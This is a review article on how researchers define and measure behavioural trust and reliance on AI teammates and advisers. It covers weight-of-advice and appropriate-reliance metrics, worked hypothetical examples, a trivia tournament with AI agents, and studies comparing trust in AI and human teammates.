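# Behavioural trust in AI teammates, and whether it carries over from decision tasks to creative tasks

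## What does it mean to trust an AI teammate?

Trust in an AI system is a person's willingness to depend on it when something is at stake and the outcome is uncertain. Researchers can't observe this attitude directly, so they either ask people how much they trust the system or watch what people do with it. Behavioural trust is trust inferred from what people do, such as taking the system's advice, handing it work, keeping its text or letting it act unchecked.

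Suppose a marketing manager uses the same AI for three jobs in one day. In the morning she is leaning towards the cheaper of two packaging suppliers, but when she asks the AI, it recommends the other and she switches. Next she has it draft a spring campaign and keeps about two thirds of the text. In the afternoon she tells it to email the campaign to four thousand customers, and she doesn't read the emails before they go out. An observer could put a number on each episode, but it isn't clear that the numbers would measure the same thing. The switch shows that the advice changed her choice. Keeping two thirds of the draft may show that she liked it, or that she had no time to revise it. Sending the emails unread exposes her to a mistake she has no chance to catch.

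### Trust, reliance and risk

Most researchers start from a definition of trust between people that comes from management theory. *An Integrative Model of Organizational Trust* (Mayer, Davis and Schoorman, 1995) defines trust as a willingness to be vulnerable to another party's actions because you expect them to do something that matters to you, whether or not you can monitor or control them. In this model, people judge whether someone is trustworthy by their ability, benevolence and integrity. Ability is skill within a particular domain. Benevolence is wanting to do good to the person who trusts, apart from any profit motive. Integrity is keeping to principles that this person finds acceptable. People also differ in how readily they trust anyone, which matters most before they know much about the other party.

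Trust is specific to a domain because ability is. Mayer and colleagues gave the example of a technically gifted employee whom coworkers trust with analysis but not with making first contact with an important customer. They wrote that the question "Do you trust them?" must be followed by "trust them to do what?" They also asked whether trust on one task would raise trust on an unrelated one, and suspected that judgements of ability might not extend to the second task. Carry-over is an effect of trust formed in one task on trust or reliance in a later, different task.

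Their model separates trust from acting on it, since only the action carries risk. They proposed that a person weighs her trust against the risk she sees in the situation and goes ahead only if the trust is greater. The marketing manager might therefore let the AI email forty customers but not four thousand, though her opinion of it hasn't changed. Monitoring is a way of avoiding the risk in this model, so a researcher should score it in reverse. If the manager reads every email before it goes out, she is being cautious, even though the AI wrote them all.

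Reliance is the observable act of using an AI's advice, output or action. Delegation is a form of reliance in which a person hands over a decision or a piece of work instead of doing it. *The Relationship Between Trust, Control, and Automation Reliance in High-Demand Aviation Tasks* (Ranes, Vogl and Atchley, 2025) adds the condition that the operator could have done the task by hand. A manager who speaks no French and has the AI translate her campaign is relying on it, but her case does not meet this condition because she could not have translated the campaign herself.

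None of this shows whether the reliance was wise. The vocabulary for that came from human-factors research, the study of how people work with machines. In 1997 Parasuraman and Riley distinguished misuse of automation, which is relying on it too much, from disuse, which is using it too little. Misuse shows up as lapses in monitoring or as biased decisions. Disuse often follows from frequent false alarms, which occur because designers forget how rare real emergencies are when they set the alarm's sensitivity. Parasuraman and Riley used a third term, abuse, for when designers and managers automate a job without regard to what is left for the human operator.

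Researchers now call misuse "over-reliance" and disuse "under-reliance". In studies of advice, over-reliance means accepting wrong advice, and under-reliance means rejecting right advice. Appropriate reliance means following the AI when it is right and not when it is wrong. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviews 22 experiments that tried to measure appropriate reliance. It points out that someone who accepts everything from a very accurate system will score well but is only complying, because appropriate reliance requires some ability to tell good advice from bad.

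Outside advice studies, the definitions have to be broader. Over-reliance means using output that the person should have rejected, changed or checked, and under-reliance means turning down output that would have improved the result. The manager may therefore have over-relied by not checking the four thousand emails, even if they happen to be fine.

### From autopilots to language models

Lee and See, in *Trust in automation* (2004), applied the theory of trust between people to machines. They had in mind accidents in which people relied too much on automation. Pilots who trusted the autopilot of their Airbus A320 failed to take manual control as it crashed the plane. The crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* did not step in when the navigation system malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours and ran aground. Operators in paper mills made the opposite mistake, rejecting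 automated controllers and losing much of the benefit. Lee and See proposed aiming for trust that matches what the machine can do, rather than for more trust.

They split the fit between trust and capability into three parts. Calibration is the match between how much a person trusts a system and how capable it is. Trust that exceeds capability is overtrust, and trust that falls short of it is distrust. Resolution is how finely trust varies with capability, so a person with poor resolution trusts an excellent system and a mediocre one about equally. Specificity can be functional or temporal. A person with high functional specificity trusts or distrusts particular functions of a system separately, while someone with low functional specificity judges the system as a whole. High temporal specificity means that trust changes as capability changes from moment to moment.

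*Collaborative human-AI trust (CHAI-T)* (McGrath, Duenser and colleagues, 2024) explains that Lee and See recast the three factors of trust for automation, because benevolence seems to require intentions, which automation lacked. Ability became performance, meaning how well the system performs now and has performed in the past. Integrity became process, meaning whether the way the system works suits the situation and the operator's goals. Benevolence became purpose, meaning what the designers intended the system to do.

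This theory was developed for equipment with a fixed set of functions, and it fits the marketing manager's AI less well. She sees the same interface and the same style of writing whether she wants a supplier, a slogan or a mass mailing, and she has no list of modes to distinguish, so functional specificity is presumably harder to achieve than in a cockpit. The purpose of a general-purpose system is also too broad for her to infer much from it about any one job.

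*Principles for understanding trust in artificial intelligence* (Everett, Claessens and colleagues, 2026) argues that trust is something people infer. Engineers can make a system safe and reliable, but they cannot program people's trust in it, because trust comes from the impressions people form, often quickly and from slight cues. People may therefore trust a system more or less than it deserves. The paper emphasises moral judgements as well as performance. People consider whether a system works and also whether it is honest and means well, even when nobody has shown that it can have intentions.

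Everett and colleagues also treat trust as dependent on the setting, asking "Trust which AI to do what?" In a survey of 48,340 people that they cite, almost half were willing to trust AI overall, but respondents trusted AI in healthcare more than generative AI or AI for managing staff. A person's own motives matter too. In one experiment with dice, people were more likely to cheat when they could delegate the decision to an opaque algorithm, which looks more like making use of the algorithm than having confidence in it. Trust also changes as systems and habits change, though the evidence for this is thinner. Everett and colleagues acknowledge that much of the research they cite took measurements at only one point in time, and that findings about the algorithms of a decade ago may not hold for language models.

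Some philosophers argue that people can rely on an AI, as they rely on a chair, but cannot trust it in the full sense, because it can neither act from goodwill nor respond to a commitment. Mayer and colleagues similarly wrote that a farmer who plants crops takes a risk on the weather but does not trust it. Their definition, though, requires only that the trusting person *perceive* the other party as acting with a will of its own. Everett and colleagues report evidence that many people do see AI this way, as participants found it natural to say "I trust the AI" but not "I trust the moon". The philosophers may well be right about what trust ought to mean, but researchers can still measure the attitude people report towards AI systems and compare it with how those people behave.

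### What makes an AI a teammate

An AI teammate has its own part in a shared task, and its work and the person's depend on each other, whereas an adviser gives an opinion and leaves the rest to the person. Georganta and Ulfert (2024), in *My colleague is an AI! Trust differences between AI and human teammates*, similarly define AI teammates as autonomous technologies that work alongside people and fill a distinct role in the team's performance. McGrath and colleagues add that the collaboration has to last beyond a single exchange, with each side responding to the other's input over time. By these criteria, the AI that recommends a supplier is an adviser. It becomes more like a teammate if the manager edits its campaign, it adjusts the mailing to her edits, and they use the customers' replies to work on the next draft together.

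Researchers still dispute whether "teammate" is the right word for an AI. Choudhuri, Meijer and colleagues (2026), in *What Makes a Great Co-Worker in an AI-Native Workplace?*, interviewed 22 people at Microsoft and surveyed 1,534 more. They added cooperativeness to Mayer's three factors to cover the demands of coordination, and found workers divided over whether an AI should show warmth, take initiative or take responsibility for outcomes. An AI may be unable to answer for its work or repair a relationship after a failure, as a human colleague can. This affects trust because if the mailing goes wrong, the manager has no colleague to share the blame, so she may have more to lose by delegating to the AI than to a person of equal skill.

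Researchers use the word "team" loosely. Hughes and Habli (2026), in *What Types of Human-AI Teams Exist?*, coded 54 experimental studies of human-AI teams and found five main types, from an AI assistant to groups whose members all work together. The AI's work included advising others in 32 of the studies and managing others in two. In 18 studies, the human's job was to accept or reject a recommendation and make the final decision. Much of the evidence about AI teammates therefore comes from studies of AI advisers.

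### Three kinds of task

The manager's day includes a decision task, a generative task and an agentic task. These tasks differ in what a researcher measuring reliance can compare the person's behaviour with.

A decision task ends in a choice or an estimate that someone can score as right, wrong or close. Whether a mole is cancerous has a clear answer. The best choice of supplier is less clear, but in an experiment the researcher can set the facts so that one supplier is better. Because there is an answer, the researcher can classify each act of reliance as appropriate or inappropriate. The usual method is the judge-adviser design, in which a person answers, sees advice and then gives a final answer. When the answers are numbers, the researcher can calculate the weight of advice, which is how far the person moved toward the advice as a share of the distance between it and their first estimate.

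A generative task produces a text, image, idea or design, and has no single right answer. Researchers can still measure adoption, meaning how much of the AI's output ends up in the person's own work, but adoption alone doesn't show whether the person relied on the AI too much. If a manager keeps two thirds of a campaign drafted by an AI, somebody has to judge the campaign before calling her reliance excessive, and judges can disagree.

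In an agentic task, the AI takes a series of actions, such as editing files or sending messages. Each action can change the conditions for the next, and some are hard to undo. If the first email in a mailing contains the wrong discount code, it can reach four thousand inboxes before anyone complains. Relying on the AI consists largely of not interrupting or checking it, so a researcher has to look at the permissions the person granted and the checks they skipped, such as opening the log or asking for a preview, as well as at the finished work. Agentic tasks also tend to include the other kinds of task, since an AI that runs a mailing must choose recipients and write subject lines.

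Far more of the existing evidence comes from tasks with set or correct answers than from open-ended ones. Of the 54 studies Hughes and Habli reviewed, 52 included problems with a predetermined or correct solution among the human's duties, and 29 included open-ended problems, which cover planning as well as producing new ideas. Their search stopped in April 2025, so it missed later work on AI agents.

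### Why people's words and actions part

Lee and See used a model from social psychology to explain how trust leads to use. Beliefs about a system shape an attitude towards it, the attitude shapes an intention, and the intention becomes behaviour if circumstances allow. Trust is the attitude, so someone can trust a system and still not use it. An operator may trust the automation and intend to use it but run out of time to switch it on, or find that setting it up takes more effort than it saves. Workload and confidence in one's own skill also affect behaviour without any change in trust. So the manager may think the AI writes good copy and still write the campaign herself because she is quicker or enjoys it.

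Raees and Papangelis note that a person may also have to rely on a system they have little trust in. Mayer and colleagues had earlier observed that people will cooperate with someone they distrust if they have no alternative or if a third party would punish any betrayal. A manager with no copywriter and a deadline that evening is in much the same position. Everett and colleagues cite a cross-cultural study in which participants said they trusted AI moral advisers less than human ones, yet changed their judgements by similar amounts after advice from either.

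Ranes and colleagues found a gap between how much people said they trusted automation and how much they used it in a flight simulator. Seventeen military aviators each completed four trials of a task battery with four subtasks running at once, and they could hand any subtask to automation that was correct either 70% or 90% of the time. They also filled in questionnaires on their general readiness to trust technology and their trust in this particular system. General readiness predicted trust in the system, but neither predicted how much the aviators used it. They delegated more on the tracking and resource-management subtasks, which change constantly, and they more often accepted the system's prompts to switch on automation when their mental workload was high.

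With seventeen people, a failure to find a link between trust and use is weak evidence that no link exists. However, subtask type and workload did show effects in the same sample, which suggests that any effect of trust was smaller than theirs. A researcher who sees only the behaviour cannot tell which of these factors caused it. To address this problem, Mayer and colleagues proposed in 1995 either asking people how much risk they see in the action or building a simulation that offers a few possible responses, each with a clearly different amount of risk.

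## How is trust measured when there is a right answer?

Most studies of decision tasks use the judge-adviser design, which psychologists developed to study how people take advice from one another. *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* (Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues, 2025) reports that studies with an AI adviser surged around 2020. In a typical experiment, a participant decides without help whether a hotel review is fake. She then sees the AI's answer, sometimes with an explanation or a confidence score, and either keeps her own answer or changes it.

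The simplest measure is the agreement rate, the share of final answers that match the AI's. The switch rate is the share of disagreements in which participants drop their own answer and take the AI's. Some experiments also let participants hand a case to the AI before they see its answer. The delegation rate is the share of eligible cases they hand over. Delegation comes closest to trust as Mayer and colleagues defined it, because participants accept a result they haven't seen. Economists use the same principle in the trust game, in which a player sends money to a partner who may keep it.

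When the answers are numbers, researchers use the weight of advice:

weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate)

Suppose a participant guesses that a jar holds 40 sweets, the AI says 60, and she settles on 55. Her estimate has moved 15 of the 20 sweets towards the AI's, so her weight of advice is 15/20, or 0.75. A person who ignores the advice scores 0, and one who adopts it fully scores 1. Moving away from the advice gives a negative score. If the first estimate equals the advice, the score is undefined because the denominator is zero.

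A researcher can calculate all four of these measures without knowing the right answer. If the jar holds 58 sweets, the participant greatly improved her guess by moving from 40 to 55, and if it holds 42, she made a good guess worse, but her weight of advice is 0.75 in both cases.

### Two readers who switch equally often

In *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023) proposed two measures that account for whether the person and the AI were each right. They exclude all cases where the person and the AI start with the same answer. For example, if someone calls a review fake, sees that the AI agrees, and keeps her answer, it is unclear whether she relied on the AI or on herself.

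When the two disagree, there are four possible outcomes. If the person was wrong and the AI right, she can switch, which is correct reliance on the AI, or keep her answer, which is under-reliance. If she was right and the AI wrong, she can keep her answer, which is correct self-reliance, or switch, which is over-reliance. Schemmer and colleagues turn these outcomes into two rates:

relative AI reliance = switches to the AI's right answer / cases where the person was wrong and the AI right

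relative self-reliance = right answers kept / cases where the person was right and the AI wrong

Someone with perfect judgment would score 100% on both. Schemmer and colleagues don't expect anyone to achieve this in practice, because some AI errors follow no pattern a person could detect.

A hypothetical example shows why two rates are needed. Two readers, A and B, each make the same 100 yes-or-no decisions with the same AI. Alone, each reader would get 60 right and the AI would get 80 right. Both readers keep their answers whenever the AI agrees with them.

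| Before the advice | Cases | A's right answers at the end | B's right answers at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both right | 48 | 48 | 48 |
| Both wrong | 8 | 0 | 0 |
| Only the AI right | 32 | 24 | 30 |
| Only the person right | 12 | 3 | 9 |
| Total | 100 | 75 | 87 |

A switches to the AI's answer in 24 of the 32 cases where only the AI is right, and in 9 of the 12 where only she is right. B switches in 30 of the first group and 3 of the second. Each switches in 33 of 44 disagreements, or 75%. Both also have an agreement rate of 89%, because each gives the AI's answer in those 33 cases and in the 56 where they agreed with it from the start. Yet A finishes with 75% correct and B with 87%. A would have scored higher by always copying the AI, while B scored higher than both the AI and his own unaided answers.

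A's relative AI reliance is 75% and her relative self-reliance is 25%. B's rates are 94% and 75%. A switched in three quarters of the cases where the AI was right and three quarters of the cases where it was wrong. She could have expected the same rates if she had switched at random three times in four. Frequent switching shows that a person relies heavily on the AI, but not that they judge well when to rely on it.

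Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues (2025), in *AI Reliance and Decision Quality*, calculated how much accuracy can vary between people who follow an AI equally often. If an AI is right in seven cases out of ten and a person follows it in seven out of ten, she scores 100% when those are the cases it gets right. She scores 40% if she follows all three of its wrong answers and overrides three of its right ones, and she can expect 58% if she can't tell its right answers from its wrong ones. A person who follows too few of the AI's recommendations cannot improve on its accuracy. With an AI that is right 90% of the time, she has to follow more than 80% of its recommendations to have any chance of beating it.

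Researchers who test aids such as explanations could judge two of them equally good if they report only decision accuracy, even when the aids affect people's reliance on the AI differently. Schoeffer and colleagues imagine two aids that both raise accuracy from 50% to 60%. One makes people follow the AI less often but more selectively, and the other makes them follow it almost every time.

### What happens with real participants

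Schemmer and colleagues tested their measures on 200 people, who each judged whether 16 hotel reviews were genuine or fake. Half of the participants saw only the AI's verdict, and the other half also saw highlights on the words that had influenced it. The AI was 86% accurate overall, but the researchers chose the reviews so that half of its verdicts were wrong. Relative AI reliance was 39% with the highlights and 30% without them, a borderline significant difference (p = 0.05). Relative self-reliance was around 70% in both groups.

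In the study by Schemmer and colleagues, people in the group without explanations switched to the AI's answer in 30% of the cases where the AI was right and they were wrong, and in 28% of the cases where the AI was wrong and they were right. They mostly kept their first answers whatever the AI said, which suggests that they couldn't recognise wrong advice. Schemmer and colleagues drew the opposite conclusion from the group's high self-reliance, 72%. In the group with explanations, the switching rates were 39% and 31%, so those people may have had some ability to tell good advice from bad, but not much.

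The participants also rated how much they trusted the AI on a seven-point scale. The average was 4.45 without explanations and 4.40 with them, so the ratings did not reflect the difference in the groups' behaviour. However, *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) found that people who said they relied more on the AI also followed its recommendations more often, with a correlation of 0.425. This correlation accounts for about 18% of the variation in how often people followed the AI, so a questionnaire is a poor substitute for observing their behaviour.

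Relative AI reliance and relative self-reliance can also move in opposite directions. *Follow Me, Everything Is Alright (or Not)* reports an experiment in which 126 people classified images. Explanations shown with confidence scores made people better at resisting wrong advice (higher relative self-reliance) but worse at accepting right advice (lower relative AI reliance). The same would happen if the explanations had simply made people warier of all advice.

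If an AI is right more often than not, people can raise a single score for appropriate reliance just by following the AI more. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) reports that explanations raised such a score by 2.1 percentage points in one comparison and 3.8 in another. However, their effect on how often people followed the AI's advice did not detectably differ between right and wrong advice. When the AI was wrong, people corrected it in 40.0% of cases without explanations and 37.7% with them, a difference that could easily be chance. The paper warns against taking the higher score as evidence that people had become better at telling right advice from wrong.

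### One word, several formulas

Researchers have not agreed on how to measure appropriate reliance. Raees and Papangelis sorted the 22 experiments in their review by how they view reliance. Ten use a "traditional" view, which leaves out the person's first answer. Another ten use the approach of Schemmer and colleagues. The other two use a "dominance" view, which is about whether the AI's influence improved or damaged the decision. This view has a name for every combination of first answer, advice and final answer, even the one where the first answer and the advice are both wrong but the final answer is right.

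The experiments also differ in what they report. Sixteen report plain accuracy, 13 a rate of over-reliance and only eight a rate of under-reliance. Ten report relative AI reliance and nine relative self-reliance. Eight report agreement, eight report switching and one reports the weight of advice. Twenty of the 22 also collected ratings, such as trust, confidence or usefulness.

Even when two studies report the same thing by name, they may have calculated it differently. "Over-reliance" can be a share of all the wrong advice, of the cases where the person was right and the AI wrong, or of all disagreements. The formula in the appendix to the review uses all disagreements. These are the results for readers A and B:

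| Over-reliance as a share of | Reader A | Reader B |
|---|---|---|
| All wrong advice | 17 of 20 (85%) | 11 of 20 (55%) |
| Cases where only the person was right | 9 of 12 (75%) | 3 of 12 (25%) |
| All disagreements | 9 of 44 (20%) | 3 of 44 (7%) |

The first row includes the eight cases in which the reader and the AI made the same mistake from the start. A's behaviour is the same in all three rows, so someone who finds 75% over-reliance in one study and 20% in another may only be looking at two formulas. (The same appendix prints the weight of advice upside down, which would turn the 0.75 in the jar example into 1.33.)

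The experiments have other limits. Twenty of the 22 recruited laypeople or crowd workers, and nearly half used tasks unrelated to the participants' expertise. Seven simulated the AI instead of using a real one. Raees and Papangelis also note that most studies measure reliance one interaction at a time, so they provide little evidence of how reliance develops as people gain experience with a system.

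### A trivia tournament with AI teammates

Gor, Sung and colleagues (2026), in *AI, Take the Wheel*, avoided some of these problems by studying people who were good at the task and wanted to win. They ran two live trivia tournaments, in which 23 experienced players formed nine teams and played 24 games. Before each round, every team picked two AI teammates from a pool of 16 agents built by entrants in an open competition. The players knew the agents only by nicknames such as "Magicarp". The games had two types of question, so the researchers could observe both delegation and the use of advice in the same people.

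In a "tossup", a moderator reads clues that go from hard to easy, and any player, human or AI, can buzz in and answer. A wrong answer shuts the whole team out of the question, and it also loses points if it is given before the question has been read to the end. The humans can't check an AI's answer before it buzzes, but they can mute the AI for the rest of the game, so leaving it unmuted is a form of delegation. In one game, an AI buzzed in on a clue about a large-headed man in a multicoloured top hat and answered "Willy Wonka" with 90% confidence. The correct answer was Christ, and the team immediately asked to mute the AI.

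Gor and colleagues estimated what would have happened if teams had muted their AIs earlier, later or not at all. Eight of the nine teams scored more by muting their AIs than they would have by leaving them on, and these eight achieved 79% of the largest possible gain. The ninth, a strong team, muted too readily. Only 9% of muting decisions came at the best moment. 73% came too late, when the AI might already have lost the team points, and 18% came too early, by an average of about ten questions in a twenty-question game.

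The best moment here is the best in hindsight, given every question and every answer from the AI. A team with no information about an AI has no grounds for muting it until it fails. Some of the late decisions were therefore unavoidable and don't show that the teams trusted their AIs too much.

"Bonus" questions follow the judge-adviser design, with two AI advisers. The humans agree on an answer, see each AI's answer with its confidence and explanation, and then give a final answer. The share of correct answers rose from 42.8% before the advice to 81.7% after it, which is higher than the 77.6% the teams would have scored by always picking the better of the two AI answers.

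In 998 cases, a team started with a wrong answer or none, while at least one AI's output contained the right answer. The teams missed 3.9% of these opportunities. In 666 cases, a team started with the right answer, and an AI misled the team in 1.7% of those. Gor and colleagues conclude that under-reliance was more common than over-reliance.

That conclusion depends on the choice of denominator. In 604 of the 666 cases, at least one AI had agreed with the team's right answer, which gave the team little reason to drop it. In the other 62, neither AI agreed with the team, and teams abandoned a right answer 12.9% of the time. The comparable figure for missed opportunities, when neither AI shared the team's wrong answer, was 2.0%. So when neither AI agreed with them, teams were more likely to abandon a right answer than to keep a wrong one. The 12.9% represents only eight cases, too few to support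 a strong conclusion about this reversal, but the evidence for general under-reliance is no stronger.

About half of the missed opportunities came from 31 cases in which one AI repeated the team's wrong answer and the other gave the right one. Teams missed the opportunity in 64.5% of these cases. Teams that were confident in a wrong answer missed 16.9% of their opportunities, compared with 1.1% for teams that were unsure or had no answer to begin with.

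In the hotel-review experiment, people without explanations missed 70% of their opportunities. This result is hard to compare with the trivia players' because the two groups faced very different situations. The trivia players often knew they didn't know the answer, and their AIs were right more often than the players were. The people judging reviews always had an answer of their own, even if it was a guess, and half of the advice they saw was wrong.

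### What the person could have known

Reader A made nine mistakes by following the AI when it was wrong and eight by not following it when it was right. By that count, she relied on it slightly too much. But she scored 75% and would have scored 80% by following the AI every time, which suggests she relied on it too little.

Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, point to the same contradiction in published research. In some studies, people with AI help did worse than the AI alone, which looks like under-reliance. Yet most of their mistakes came from accepting wrong advice, which counts as over-reliance.

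They solve this by separating how often a person follows the AI from how well she chooses when to follow it. They define her reliance level as the probability that she picks the AI's answer when it differs from her own. They then compare her with an imaginary rational decision-maker who chooses between the same two answers with the same information. This decision-maker knows how likely each answer is to be right given that information, and picks the one with the higher expected payoff. The appropriate level of reliance is how often the rational decision-maker would follow the AI. A person who follows it more often than that over-relies, and one who follows it less often under-relies.

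The method requires four scores:

- The baseline is the score from always following the AI or always ignoring it, whichever is better.
- The benchmark is the score of the rational decision-maker.
- The constrained benchmark is the score of a rational decision-maker who has to follow the AI exactly as often as the real person did, but can choose the best cases in which to do so.
- The last score is the one the real person achieved.

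The reliance loss is the drop from the benchmark to the constrained benchmark, caused by following the AI too often or too seldom. The discrimination loss is the further drop to the person's own score, caused by following the AI in the wrong cases. Guo and colleagues divide each loss by the gap between the baseline and the benchmark, which is the most that working together could add.

Suppose that in the 100-decision example, each case contained enough information to work out who was right. The rational decision-maker would follow the AI in 32 of the 44 disagreements and score 92, losing only the eight cases where both answers were wrong. The readers followed it in 33, one too many. A rational decision-maker who had to follow it 33 times would score 91, so each reader's reliance loss is 1 point. A's discrimination loss is 16 points and B's is 4. Working together could have added at most 12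 points to the AI's score of 80, which is less than A lost through poor discrimination.

Suppose the cases contained no clue about who was right. The AI would still be right in 32 of the 44 disagreements, so the rational decision-maker would follow it in all 44 and score 80. B could have reached 87% only by luck. A followed the AI in only 33 disagreements, so she under-relied on it. Her nine switches to wrong answers were reasonable decisions given what she knew. Her mistakes were the 11 times she kept her own answer, including the three times it was right.

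A behaves the same way in both situations. Whether she relied on the AI too much or too little depends on what she could have known, which counting right and wrong outcomes doesn't measure. Schemmer and colleagues classify any switch from a right answer to a wrong one as over-reliance, even if the AI is right in 95 out of 100 cases that look just like this one.

Guo and colleagues applied their method to three earlier experiments. In one, by Lai and Tan, people judged hotel reviews with an AI. The AI outperformed them so consistently that even a rational decision-maker would have gained very little from also using the humans' answers. The experiment was therefore a poor test of whether people and AI can do better together.

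In another experiment, by Bansal and colleagues, people answered multiple-choice questions from a law school admission test with an AI about as accurate as they were. Explanations brought no significant improvement, and Bansal and colleagues suggested that they had made people rely on the AI too much. Guo and colleagues found that people followed the AI more often than was ideal, but that this reduced their performance very little. Following it on the wrong questions reduced their performance much more. Making these people more sceptical in general would hardly have helped, because they lacked a way to tell which of the AI's answers were wrong.

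The trivia tournament may help explain why that is difficult. Gor and colleagues found that an AI's answer was more likely to be right when its explanation showed coherent reasoning and a good understanding of the question. Teams, however, were drawn more to explanations that contained quotations or echoed the question's wording.

The method's weak point is its benchmark, because researchers have to estimate how useful the information in each case was. When every case is a different piece of text, no case repeats, so they can't directly observe how often the AI is right in cases like it. Guo and colleagues calculate an upper limit by assuming, in effect, that the rational decision-maker can learn the answer from the case, and a lower limit by grouping similar cases. Their main results use the upper limit, which counts some unavoidable errors as failures of discrimination, though they report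 that their conclusions held when they grouped the cases.

The method also does not show what people believed. Reader A may have thought the AI was better than it was, or she may have judged it correctly and not bothered to think about each case. A researcher could find out by asking her on every trial how likely she thinks the AI is to be right.

### The trouble with first answers

Most of these measures require a first answer, which 20 of the 22 experiments in the review collected. Without it, a researcher can't separate advice that changed a person's mind from advice that matched what she already thought. From her final answers alone, reader A would appear to follow right advice in 72 of 80 cases (90%) and wrong advice in 17 of 20 (85%). She would seem slightly able to tell right advice from wrong, although her switching shows no such ability. The difference comes entirely from cases in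 which she would have given the same answer without the AI.

Leaving out the cases of agreement also misses some of an AI's influence. When an AI agrees with someone, she may stop checking, or feel sure of an answer she would otherwise have reconsidered. In the trivia tournament, teams were much more likely to keep a wrong answer if one of their AIs had repeated it. The researchers could see this only because a second AI had the right answer. In an experiment with one adviser, the same cases would count as agreement and drop out of the analysis.

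Asking people for a first answer may also change how they treat the AI's advice. Schoeffer and colleagues warn that people can become anchored to their first guess, and that many decisions outside the laboratory don't start with one. For example, a doctor who opens a scan already marked by the AI never forms an independent opinion. An experiment that makes her commit to a diagnosis first may underestimate how much she relies on the AI in her normal work.

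The evidence on how much this matters is mixed. Fogliato and colleagues asked people to predict whether defendants would be arrested again. Some saw the AI's prediction straight away, and others made their own prediction first. There was no clear difference in accuracy between the two groups. However, Guo and colleagues reanalysed the data and found that the baseline and the benchmark differed between the groups, so similar accuracy may not mean that both groups made equally good use of the AI.

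First answers can also stop being independent of the AI as an experiment goes on. In *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI*, von Felten, Schöning and colleagues (2025) had 46 people decide whether fictitious patients had a cold, influenza or dengue fever. In part of the study, the advice came from an AI trained on too many dengue cases. The researchers noticed that repeated advice could influence even the answers people gave before seeing the AI's advice on a patient. If people gradually come to answer more like the AI, they will disagree with it less and have fewer occasions to switch to its answer. A researcher who counted only switches could then mistake the AI's growing influence for a decline.

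Asking people for an answer before they see the AI's can anchor them, so researchers can instead infer what they would have answered. Tejeda and colleagues, whose experiment Schoeffer and colleagues discuss, built a model of how people rely on AI that does this, and tested it on people classifying everyday images. A simpler option is to have a separate group do the task without AI. This gives the average unaided accuracy, but it doesn't show which individuals changed their minds.

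Language models make reliance harder to measure, even when a person's first answer is recorded. Older systems recommended one option, whereas a language model may argue for both options or decline to choose. Ibrahim and colleagues ask whether someone who accepts a model's argument but not its recommendation has relied on it. Her final answer differs from the AI's, so she would count as having ignored the advice under both the agreement rate and the switch rate.

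## Do people treat an AI teammate like a human one?

Experiments with AI advisers show how often people take an AI's advice, but usually not whether they would have taken the same advice from a colleague. Testing that requires a comparison group that works with a human teammate under the same conditions. In studies with such a group, people have tended to rate AI teammates a little lower than human ones. There is less evidence on whether people also behave differently towards them, and it is harder to interpret.

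### A new colleague on paper

Georganta and Ulfert asked 127 people, three quarters of them students, to imagine being the marketing expert in a five-person team planning an author's book tour. Participants read profiles of their colleagues and learned that the team was doing well. Then the data analyst moved to another project. The replacement was a "data analyst" for 68 participants and a "data analyst AI agent" for the other 59. The two profiles were otherwise the same.

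A questionnaire measured two kinds of trust. Cognitive trust is confidence that a teammate is competent and reliable. Affective trust is faith in a teammate's care and good intentions, such as feeling able to talk about difficulties and be heard. On five-point scales, participants gave the AI and the human almost equal cognitive trust (4.24 and 4.28), but they gave the AI less affective trust (3.58 against 4.02). They also rated the AI less trustworthy overall (3.75 against 4.02).

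Georganta and Ulfert measured behaviour by having participants decide how the team should divide its work and how it should react when the author's requirements changed. Each decision had a low-, a medium- and a high-trust option. When dividing the work, for example, the supervisor could assign the tasks, each member could pick their own, or the team could decide together. The two groups' choices did not detectably differ.

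The choices are weak evidence that people treat an AI teammate like a human one while saying they trust it less. They were about the whole team, and someone who wants the supervisor to assign tasks may just like clear leadership. The average score was only 0.58 on a scale from 0 to 4, so most choices were the low-trust option whoever the new analyst was, which left little room for an AI to lower the score. People who reported more trust did not score higher. The team was also imaginary, so nobody took a risk by choosing any of the options, and Georganta and Ulfert themselves call the choices behavioural intentions.

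### Pairs and trios

Participants did work together in a larger project, *Would you trust an AI team member?* (Georganta and Ulfert, 2024). It is a registered report, meaning reviewers accepted the plan before seeing any results. Teams of students designed a fitness app over text chat, first for one group of users and then for another. For each of six features, they chose among three options, one of which was correct. Each member had private information about some of the correct options, so teams had to pool what their members knew, and they earned more money if they did.

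In some teams, the researchers said that the software developer was an AI, but a participant typed its messages (the Wizard of Oz method). The developers in the all-human teams practised the same chatbot-like way of writing, which included sticking to facts and avoiding emotions. The two kinds of team therefore differed mainly in whether the developer was labelled as an AI or a human.

Together with the book-tour study, this gives three comparisons of the same two kinds of trust:

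| Average rating out of 5 | Imagined colleague: AI / human | Pairs: AI / human | Trios: AI / human |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cognitive trust | 4.24 / 4.28 | 3.95 / 4.25 | 3.93 / 3.95 |
| Affective trust | 3.58 / 4.02 | 3.40 / 3.51 | 3.21 / 3.44 |

Of the six gaps, only those in affective trust in the imagined colleague and cognitive trust in the pairs are statistically significant. People in the 247 pairs also identified less with their team if they thought their partner was an AI. In the 106 trios, which had at most one "AI" each, no difference was significant. Georganta and Ulfert suggest that a team with at least two humans could be the best place to introduce an AI.

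The evidence that team size caused the difference is weak. The pairs and the trios were separate studies, and there were fewer than half as many trios. The gap in cognitive trust shrank from 0.30 in the pairs to 0.02 in the trios, but a rough calculation from the published averages puts that change just short of statistical significance. The gap in affective trust was larger in the trios than in the pairs. The "AI" also held half of the private information in a pair but only a third in a trio, so the trios had less reason to care how good it was.

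The comparisons also disagree about which kind of trust an AI lacks. Georganta and Ulfert suggest that people in the pairs may have expected more of an AI than of a human and been disappointed once they worked with it, which couldn't happen to someone who had only read a profile. In *The Cybernetic Teammate*, a field experiment by Dell'Acqua, Ayoubi and colleagues, professionals reported more positive emotions when they worked with AI, though people can enjoy the work without believing that the AI cares.

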